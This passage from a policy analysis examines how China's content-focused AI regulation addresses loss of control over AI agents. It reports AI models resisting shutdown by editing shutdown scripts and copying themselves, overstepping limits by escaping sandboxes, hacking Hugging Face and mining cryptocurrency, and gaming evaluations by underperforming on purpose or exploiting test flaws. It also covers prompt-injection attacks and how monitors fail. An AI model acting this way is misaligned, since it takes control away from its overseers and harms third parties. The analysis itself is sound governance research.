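The CAC gave examples of seven kinds of offence. Some accounts had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots, which the agency called "digital slop". Others had posted fake disaster footage, put celebrities' faces into vulgar videos, or made disturbing cartoons featuring children. The CAC said the accounts had been handled "according to law and agreement", its stock phrase for the penalties, but cited no article of any law or rule. The agreement is presumably the platform's terms of use, which would let a platform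 close an account without any finding by a regulator.

Two of the seven kinds sound closer to control risk than they are. In one, accounts promoted software that uses AI to run social media profiles, posting and replying as if it were a real person. This software acts with little human involvement, but it does what its buyers want, so the offence is deliberate misuse. The other involved "agents" (智能体) on several platforms. These seem to have been chat characters, and the CAC objected to pornographic and other harmful material in their cover pictures, descriptions and conversations. If the operators refused to fix the problem, officials could warn or fine them, remove the app or close the service.

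Other agencies have brought content cases. In autumn 2025, Bird & Bird reported the Beijing market regulator's first case over false advertising that used AI-forged images of celebrities.

These cases all concern content, labels or filing, and the 2022 DiDi fine was about data. None of the companies was punished because its AI system had acted against its operator's intentions.

This is only weak evidence that such failures haven't happened in China. The CAC publishes examples to warn the public, so they are far from a random sample. If an agent broke into another company's server, the police might handle it as an ordinary cybersecurity case and not mention AI in their announcement. A company that caught its own agent misusing a password would also have good reasons to keep quiet, despite its reporting duty under the Cybersecurity Law.

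The enforcement cases are better evidence of what inspectors look for. A missing label is visible to anyone who opens the app, and a fake earthquake video attracts complaints. An inspector trying to find an agent that has exceeded its permissions would need to know that the agent existed, get its logs and understand them.

### How much officials can check for themselves

Sheehan argued in 2023 that Chinese regulators were building expertise by writing one targeted rule after another and reusing tools such as the registry. He also thought the CAC's leading role might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, which the agency knows best.

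The number of reviews has grown. The CAC completed 446 large-model filings in 2025, slightly more than one a day, and 133 in September and October 2026, more than two a day. This is a lot of work, because the central office is supposed to do its own technical review of every model. The CAC could have kept up by hiring engineers, getting faster with practice or reviewing models less closely, and the totals don't show which.

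Pi and colleagues could not settle the question either. They see the detailed templates as a sign that regulators understand how different algorithms work, but they doubt that officials can fully verify what companies submit. They suggest interviews and field studies to find out. Figures on technical staff, or examples of reviews that caught a serious flaw, would also help.

Platforms did much of the technical work in the enforcement cases, so the cases are a weak test of the regulator's expertise. During the 2026 campaign, companies including Douyin, Weibo and Tencent improved their recognition models and enlarged their databases of faces, voices and forbidden material. Phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi spot-checked apps in their stores. The local CAC offices mostly supervised. Beijing's office had platforms upgrade their moderation, Zhejiang's gave individual companies advice on compliance,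 and Guangdong's pressed the makers of several apps to correct violations.

Relying on companies this way makes sense for content, since a video platform loses little by deleting a fake video that a user posted. It would be riskier for AI agents, because the company best placed to notice a failure would often be the one responsible for it. A developer might describe an agent's intrusion as an ordinary software bug. The CAC would need people who could reconstruct the agent's actions from its logs to challenge that explanation, and no published case shows officials doing this.

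## What official frameworks and statements say about loss of control

TC260, the standards committee that wrote the tests for large-model filing, left loss of control out of those tests but discusses it in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee has published a version each September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. All three versions are non-binding, so companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" that would lay the groundwork for more detailed rules.

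### From a distant scenario to reported behaviour

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, as the third of three "ethical risks" after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The one-sentence entry describes a future in which AI might gather outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The official English text calls this a risk, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), paraphrases the framework more cautiously, as a possibility that could not be ruled out.

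This entry gave developers little they could act on, because there is no agreed test for self-awareness and TC260 described no behaviour that a company might already find in a model before releasing it. In its entry on cyberattacks, the committee treated AI as a tool for human attackers.

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, released on 15 September 2025, still describes loss of control as a future risk, but in more dramatic terms. In its scenario, as The Straits Times reports, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gather resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added a governing principle on "preventing loss of control" at the front of the document.

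Chinese commentators thought the change was important. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported. Wang was writing on the CAC's own website, where commentary is likely to be favorable. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, saw the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important updates, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

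By version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* had come to treat control risk as a present problem. It lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" alongside hallucination as an ordinary defect of AI models. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security measures. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

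A box below this entry gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming any company. Some models edited or disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop, and continued their task. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and entered real systems outside. The last example probably refers to the incidents of summer 2026.

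TC260 also changed its view of cyberattacks. Version 3.0 includes the case where an agent with a legitimate task decides on its own to launch an attack and carries it out, possibly without any criminal involved. The committee thinks severe cases could cause large network failures without warning.

Companies can test for much of this, for example by ordering a model to stop and seeing whether it does. But TC260 points out that such behaviour also makes safety evaluations less reliable, which would include the committee's own tests for large-model filing.

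TC260 still holds its longer-term worry. In the preface to 3.0, it describes a "self-accelerating" trend in which AI improves itself and each improvement helps produce the next. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of development will exceed what people can predict and control. The passage no longer mentions self-awareness and now describes a process that researchers could measure.

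| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where control risk appears | Last of the "ethical risks" | Also in a governing principle | In the principle, and among the risks of models and of cyberattacks |
| How TC260 describes it | Future AI copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same kind of future, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models already take access, deceive evaluators and refuse instructions; AI is starting to improve itself |
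| Measures that bear on it | Keep services within their preset scope | Human final decision, circuit breakers, one-click control, version rollback | Safety requirements from design to retirement, and a risk management framework for agents |

### What TC260 wants developers to do

The measures in version 1.0 only loosely address the risk of losing control of AI. For ethical risks, the first measures TC260 listed were filtering training data and checking outputs, which mainly address bias. Under real-world risks, the committee wrote that AI systems should not provide services beyond their preset scope. This is more relevant to control, but its purpose there was to remove features that people might abuse.

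Version 2.0 was more practical, with more than 30 measures by Geopolitechs' count, covering research, deployment, operation and use. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs. Under an appendix on trustworthy AI, human control comes first and people should keep the final decision at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer report that, for extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers", which cut a system off when it crosses a limit, and "one-click control", which lets a person intervene at once.

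The examples in version 3.0 show a weakness in this advice. A stop button is useless if it relies on a shutdown script that the model can edit. The control has to be somewhere the model can't reach, such as on a separate computer that can cut off the model's power or network access.

Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for model developers, companies that build and deploy applications, companies that run them, and users. Its appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the appendices on grading risks and on trustworthy AI combined. In the main text, TC260 sorts the risks of agents into misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted memory. Most of the examples are familiar security problems, such as stolen credentials or a poisoned tool. Control risk appears mainly under planning, where an agent may misunderstand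 what the user wants or stray from the task with no attacker involved.

The committee had earlier covered the subject at greater length in a 90-page report on autonomous agents. The report identifies 11 threats and focuses on near-term ones such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, published in the research organisation Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI interprets as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

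Officials want to check compliance through companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, which helped draft version 3.0, described this arrangement in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre acknowledged that regular professional tests were still missing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A test that can catch a model hiding its abilities is harder to build than any of these.

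In February 2026, the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), added a "frontier safety" category to its AI safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. The category includes deception and loss of control. The filing rules don't require companies to take the benchmark.

### The May 2026 opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued implementation opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. The three agencies define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Much of the text promotes agents in fields from scientific research to manufacturing.

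Item 6 sorts an agent's decisions into three classes: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make by itself. For example, a company that uses an agent to maintain its database might let only staff delete records, require approval before the agent restarts a server, and let the agent read error logs freely. The opinions give no examples of their own and don't specify who should decide how to classify each action.

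In all three classes, the user keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over its autonomous decisions, and the agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised. This is the clearest official statement in China of what keeping an agent under control means. However, it does not solve the problem of timing, because the final say is little use after an agent has done something like wipe a disk.

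In other items, the agencies say they want better tools to discover, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and they list loss of operational control as a risk alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. Item 7 calls for guardrails that work in "public, private, and specialized environments". The CAC's three AI rules mainly cover services for the public, so the mention of private environments goes beyond them, at least on paper.

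Item 11 divides agents by where companies use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant sector regulator are to decide which uses are acceptable, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

Sorting agents by sector makes sense for many harms, since a mistake by a medical agent is usually worse than a mistake by one that books meeting rooms. It works less well for control risk, because an office agent with an administrator's password can do great damage in a "low-risk" field. TC260's grading of AI risks would suit agents better because it considers how capable a system is as well as where and how widely people use it.

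#### Are the opinions binding?

The text of the opinions doesn't support accounts that treat them as law. Forkast, a news site, calls them a regulation that "mandates" the user's final say, and others have described them as enforceable from July 2026.

The document is titled "implementation opinions", and its stated purpose is to carry out the State Council's policy of spreading AI through the economy. Ministries can create penalties only through departmental rules, and this document is not a departmental rule. Its wording is consistent with that status, since most items call on unnamed parties to develop, study, explore or encourage something. In item 5, the agencies call for faster research into policies and regulations on agents, which suggests that the opinions don't already regulate them. Item 11 allows filing, testing and recall only "in accordance with" laws, regulations and standards,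 so officials would need a legal basis outside the opinions to use these measures.

The July date may come from confusion with the measures on human-like AI services, which did take effect that month. Reuters also made the opinions sound firmer than they are by writing that they "require" developers to improve their ability to intervene in an agent's behaviour. In the translation, that passage is part of an item on building better technical tools and places no duty on any particular company.

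The opinions can still affect what companies do. Officials have wide discretion in large-model filing, and a provincial office could ask an agent's maker how it had separated the three classes of decision. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly says in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that TC260's framework isn't mandatory, but regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. A company that fell short might have trouble getting its filing number, but this pressure wouldn't apply to an agent that didn't need one.

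#### The plan for mandatory standards

A mandatory national standard would go further, because Chinese law forbids companies from selling products or services that don't meet it. In item 3 of the opinions, the three agencies support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media, public security and other sectors, but they set no deadline and name no committee to write the standards. They also plan the standards by sector, so a general-purpose agent might still not be covered.

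According to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the industry ministry's technical committee on AI has started a separate project on general security requirements for agents, and CAICT has built a testbed for them. The ITU doesn't describe the planned standard as mandatory, so the mandatory agent standards are still only a plan.

### Statements from China's leaders

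Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026 and warned about loss of control, saying that AI should "always remain under human control". In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes Xi's call for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI, compiled its quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate with other countries, so it had a reason to choose the most encouraging ones.

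Two months later, TC260's principle on loss of control contained the same four elements in the same order, followed by the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. The committee had adopted a principle on this subject before Xi spoke, but his speech gave officials words they could safely repeat and a reason to treat the subject as a priority.

Premier Li Qiang had given a similar warning in June, telling a business forum in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). That source is a machine-written summary.

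In November, the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

A text in *Qiushi* shows officials what they may take seriously, but it doesn't require any agency to write a rule. The CAC director's essay, published in the same journal a month later, gave no example of a system acting against its operator, partly because its topic was the online environment. Even so, the head of the agency most likely to draft a binding rule hadn't taken up the November essay's main warning.

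Leaders also mean other dangers when they speak about AI security. The day before version 3.0 came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. His concern is mainly what rivals might do with a powerful system. It could bring money and attention to AI security without leading to any checks on Chinese companies' own agents.

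Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was aimed mostly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and was not chiefly diplomacy. The CAC launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event, although a United Nations meeting was due the following week. Their argument also applies to version 3.0, which had the same kind of launch shortly before talks between China and the United States. Some of the language about loss of control does have a foreign audience, and TC260 publishes its frameworks in English as well as Chinese.

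A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Xi's later speech and the November essay suggest that the leadership now accepts the danger in principle, but it remains unclear how much China would slow its industry to reduce that danger.

### Are limits on computing, credit and permissions enough?

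Many Chinese experts think that American fears of runaway AI are exaggerated. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that the frightening scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, while a real agent needs a person or company to supply its computing power, money and access. Computing quotas limit how many copies of itself the agent could run, credit ceilings limit what it could buy, and permissions determine which systems it can enter. Its operator can also always switch it off.

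In a report on AI risks, CAICT rated loss of control as very severe but unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT therefore gave it "medium-low priority" but recommended that researchers keep monitoring it.

Companies can impose limits without understanding what goes on inside a model, and an inspector can check a spending cap far more easily than a model's intentions. Limits would also stop many accidents with today's agents, for example by denying an agent the write access it would need to delete a database.

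But these limits work only if something outside the agent enforces them and the agent can't get around them. Version 3.0 describes models that took permissions nobody had given them and used configuration errors to escape isolation. An agent that finds an administrator's password can use the administrator's permissions without anyone raising its own. TC260's description of current models therefore undermines the assumption that a limit will hold once it is set.

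Speakers at the China National Computer Congress in October 2026 gave further reasons for doubt, according to China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026). Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data.

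Both sides can use this story. The agent ignored a boundary the student had set, which is what the pessimists fear. But it could do so only because it had access to the work computer, and stricter permissions would have saved the data. The case suggests that permissions are valuable and that people often set them badly, even those who work on computer security.

Wei Tao, chief technology security officer at the financial technology company Ant Group, worried more about gullible AI agents than malicious ones. Wei called them clever but naive, and said that attackers could reach them through the databases and tools they rely on. People also direct agents mainly in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to set precise limits. A rule that an agent may not open a certain file is much easier for a computer to enforce than an instruction to fix the database without doing anything unreasonable.

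A speaker at the same congress proposed four rules. Under them, an AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its final goal, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and use resources and tools but not obtain more resources or widen its permissions on its own authority. The limits on resources and permissions are close to what the sceptics of runaway AI already recommend. Those on goals and self-improvement cover dangers that a credit ceiling doesn't address.

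Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for the sceptics. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 conference in Shanghai that it could lead to loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI has strong reasons to give the system a lot of computing power and broad access to its code, so quotas and permissions would be loosest where the sceptics most depend on them.

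Limits on resources and access are a sensible first requirement for ordinary agents, and a regulator could write them into a rule fairly quickly. The limits would need independent enforcement and tests of whether an agent can get round them. Sceptics and pessimists could agree on this even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Will the guidance become binding?

Chinese guidance often comes before binding rules, and some of TC260's work has already followed this pattern. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the US standards institute's voluntary risk framework, but expect China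 to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

The legislature could also pass an AI law, which could set penalties and duties that a departmental rule can't. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft. Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation.

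Alternatively, the risk of losing control of AI may remain in documents that carry no penalties, while binding rules continue to focus on content. Sheehan and Singer think China's binding AI rules have so far been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and they doubt that this priority will change. The labeling standards, which moved fastest after version 1.0, fit this view because they deal with what people see.

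When writing texts that companies would have to use, TC260 has tended to reduce or drop its coverage of loss of control. The national standard for generative AI dropped the committee's earlier warning about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The standard took effect less than seven weeks after version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework gave loss of control its own principle. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

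The history of the recommendation rules also supports the hopeful view less than it first appears. The CAC had already published a draft of those rules when the Guiding Opinions came out, but there was no such draft when the agent opinions came out, and the agencies were still calling for research into what the rules should be.

The evidence so far suggests that Chinese regulators back their content rules with penalties but address loss of control through guidance. This isn't strong evidence of what they will do in future, because loss of control is a newer subject. The recommendation rules came five years after the first complaints about Toutiao, and only two years have passed since TC260's first framework. But the CAC drafted its generative AI rule quickly, which shows that it can move fast when it wants to.

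The mandatory standards for agents will be a better guide than another speech to whether China is regulating loss of control. If they require companies to prove that a person can stop an agent, and apply to agents that never face the public, binding rules will have begun to address that risk. If they mainly cover labels, accuracy and lawful output, the agencies will have extended the content system to a new product.

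## What recent AI incidents and tests show about gaps in a service-based system

Chinese regulators have not published a case in which an AI system acted against its operator, so nobody has seen how they would apply the rules to one. But several such incidents became public in 2026, including one at an Alibaba-affiliated research team. Each raises the questions of whether the developer was offering a public service, whether it would have had a filing, whether the required tests would have revealed the behaviour, and whom the developer would have had to tell.

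### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual filters switched off. The agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, escaped a sandbox without internet access and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

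Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The scale became clear only in August, when METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

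This is a clear case of control risk. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test.

If a developer in Beijing had run the same test, the research exemption in the generative AI measures would have applied because the developer would not have been offering a public service. The unreleased model would therefore have had no filing. A model already available to the public would have had one, but the filing tests consist of questions and answers, so they would not have placed the model in a network it could try to escape.

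China's rules cover incident reporting better. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to report incidents that endanger cybersecurity, whether or not AI caused them. OpenAI's agents moved between machines inside its research network before they reached the internet. In a similar case in China, the developer and the victim would each have had an incident on their own network, and both would probably have had to report it to the authorities.

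American AI-specific laws were arguably weaker here. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reads California's law as excluding OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, but they doubt that the incident meets every part of the definition. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

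A Chinese report might still have left out the most important facts. The reporting duty isn't specific to AI, so a developer could describe the intrusion without explaining what it had asked the agents to do, how secure the sandbox was or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena list all three among the things outsiders need to know to judge how worrying the incident was. The report would also go to the authorities, who might never publish it.

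### An Alibaba-affiliated agent in training

The second case happened under Chinese law. A research team affiliated with Alibaba was training an agent called ROME to carry out long tasks with software tools. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a training system that runs the agent in sandboxes meant to be secure. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, which set off internal security alarms. The researchers wrote that nobody had told it to do either.

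The team wasn't offering ROME to the public, so the CAC's rules required no filing and no tests. The Cybersecurity Law applied to the network, and the alarms suggest that the network's ordinary protections worked. It is less clear whether the team had to report anything. A connection to an outside computer could endanger a network, but a company that caught it quickly could argue that no reportable incident occurred. The public learned of the episode because the researchers chose to write about it.

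The trial measures on AI ethics review came out in April 2026, after this incident. They would probably cover a similar project today, and a committee could ask beforehand how the team planned to contain the agent.

ROME is useful evidence that control risk already exists inside Chinese laboratories. However, the account comes entirely from the team that built the agent, and Axios reports no harm to anyone outside the laboratory.

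### Kimi K3 and a disputed escape

In August 2026 news spread that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got past a sandbox from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, ran the test by itself using AISI's free software (Insurance Journal, 2026), though some reports gave the impression that AISI had made the discovery. AISI told reporters that the company had offered no evidence for its claims, and that any problem came from how the company had configured the software. Kimi K3 didn't try to break into other companies' websites.

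This is weak evidence of control risk, because the model used an opening that someone had left and did not have to overcome much. Frontier Security's main complaint was also about criminal use rather than control. Its chief executive said that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model". Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* likewise reports the researchers' fear that "adversarial actors" could use it.

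UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, provides better evidence about Kimi K3. The institutes had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The test measured the model's ability to attack a network without active defenders. Because the model was following instructions, the results don't show whether it would attack unasked.

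Moonshot would need a large-model filing to offer Kimi K3 as a chatbot in China. The tests for that filing could show whether the model gives forbidden answers, but they don't include a sandbox to escape or a network to attack. The generative AI measures also don't clearly require anyone to report an escape. They require providers to report illegal output, and a model's escape from a sandbox in another organization's laboratory is not output in the ordinary sense.

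### What Shanghai AI Laboratory tests

Chinese researchers already run tests that come much closer to the risk of losing control of AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research body, on cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

In the self-replication test, each model ran as an agent providing a service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. The researchers told it to keep the service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down its running copies. The process also shut down any new copies started in the same place, so the agent had to set up a separate copy that the process didn't touch to succeed.

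Of 21 model variants, seven managed this at least once. The table shows those seven and two that didn't.

| Model | Runs in which it launched a copy | Runs in which it set up a separate copy | Runs in which it tried for more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
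| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

These results are easy to overinterpret. The researchers told the agents to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, so setting up a separate copy was a reasonable way to do the job, and Liu and colleagues score it as completing the task. No operator ordered the agents to stop. The last column is more worrying, because some agents kept making copies they had no use for. An earlier experiment by the laboratory bears even more directly on the risk of losing control, because the threat of shutdown led some models to try to copy themselves even though the researchers had forbidden it.

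The sample is also small and old. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per model, and the models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

Another test exposed agents running on ten newer models to malicious code in an online repository, and between 82 and 95 percent of the attacks succeeded. When the researchers added a written reminder to treat outside code as unsafe, the success rate fell to about 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but stayed between 60 and 89 percent for all six Chinese models. This is partly an ordinary security test, because an attacker wrote the code. It still suggests that a company using these Chinese models couldn't keep an agent within limits through written instructions alone.

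A company can get a filing number without taking any such test. The other Chinese work in this area is voluntary too. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers for four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies pledged in December 2024 to assess their models for safety before release, and that five more signed an updated version of the pledge in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but hasn't published the results.

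### How much a few cases can prove

OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an internal test. This one incident shows a gap in a service-based system, because a duty that starts when a developer launches a public service can start too late.

The cases can't show how common such behaviour is, because the public hears mainly about incidents that somebody chose to disclose. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, a rough rate of one in 47,000, according to the news site ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs, the sample size in China's filing standard, would miss the behaviour about 98 percent of the time. But the rate depends heavily on the tests, since many evaluations may have given the model no chance to break into anything.

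*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely. Much of that evidence comes from artificial settings. The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception because the victim was a real company. But OpenAI had switched off its filters and asked for hacking, so the incident reveals little about how agents behave during routine tasks such as booking meeting rooms.

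Cases from abroad also cannot show what Chinese officials would do. Officials might act well beyond the text of the rules, as they did when they punished ByteDance before there was a rule on recommendation algorithms.

### Does the content inheritance make control risk harder to regulate?

The case for blaming the CAC's content rules depends on five claims. Some are much stronger than others, and some would be true of almost any regulator.

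#### Duties begin at public release

The Hugging Face and ROME incidents support this claim directly, since both happened in settings where the CAC's AI rules impose no requirements. An agent is most likely to have weak safeguards and broad permissions inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that developers often make internal use of model versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs.

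China could narrow this gap. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, ifeng reported. This is still only a plan, but a binding rule along these lines would cover ROME.

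A harder problem for this claim is that countries without China's system of content control have similar gaps. Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and a proposed US federal law, and found that internal systems could escape oversight under all of them. Under the federal proposal, for example, the government could enforce the rules only once a company released a system externally. Kwon and Casper blame assumptions from product regulation, which a legislator could hold without any interest in censorship: that development ends before use begins, that danger comes from outside users, and that duties should start when a product reaches the market.

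China's exemption is still unusually wide. A company that uses generative AI only internally is exempt from the CAC's measures, whether it uses the AI for research or to run a factory. The EU's act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and the act's main exemption is for systems built and used only for scientific research. California and New York require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their internal use.

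However, it isn't clear that the exemption came from the CAC. The CAC's draft may have had a broader scope, and the written exemption appeared only after six other regulators had joined. The inheritance explains the public-opinion trigger much better than it explains the research exemption.

#### Tests examine answers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares several countries' rules and concludes that China's cover AI output more completely than any others but cover agents "not at all". Bisconti and colleagues note, however, that agent services overlap with generative AI services, so the same security assessment applies before a public launch. These views are compatible because a company that offers an agent to the public has to file it, but the tests would be much the same as for a chatbot.

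The CAC could add other tests, building on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work. It could also borrow from METR, whose *june 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much it did to hide this. An agent that deletes the wrong file and admits it would score low on both, but a percentage of acceptable answers can't separate that kind of mistake from a deliberate, hidden violation.

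Better tests would still leave some problems unsolved. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned on a message board, so a tester who examined one agent at a time could miss behaviour that appears only when hundreds work together. Agents can also change after a test. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and some rewrote the files containing their own basic instructions. In one reassuring result, four models given one agent's rewritten file all became slightly or considerably harder to trick with planted instructions. But the agents had changed without any update from a company, and China's standard calls for a new assessment only after an "important" update.

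Any regulator would face these problems. China's current tests look as they do because its AI regulation grew out of content regulation, which also gave the CAC a review process it could use for better tests.

#### Released weights leave the provider's hands

The CAC regulates services partly by making providers fix them or, if necessary, by closing them down. Neither measure works for a copy of Kimi K3 on someone else's computer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that China's service rules give officials no power to recall copies held abroad.

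This is true, but it has little to do with content. No country can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, whichever agency is in charge. Releasing weights also has safety benefits, because outsiders can examine and use a model without the developer's permission. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face analysed the July intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more restricted American models were less useful for the job.

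The best time to test an open-weight model is before release, while the developer can still change it or decide to keep it private. A rule on publishing weights could require such testing, but China's AI rules inherited a focus on providing services and don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights. Applying the testing duty to the release of weights would take a small change in wording, though it would burden an industry that China wants to promote.

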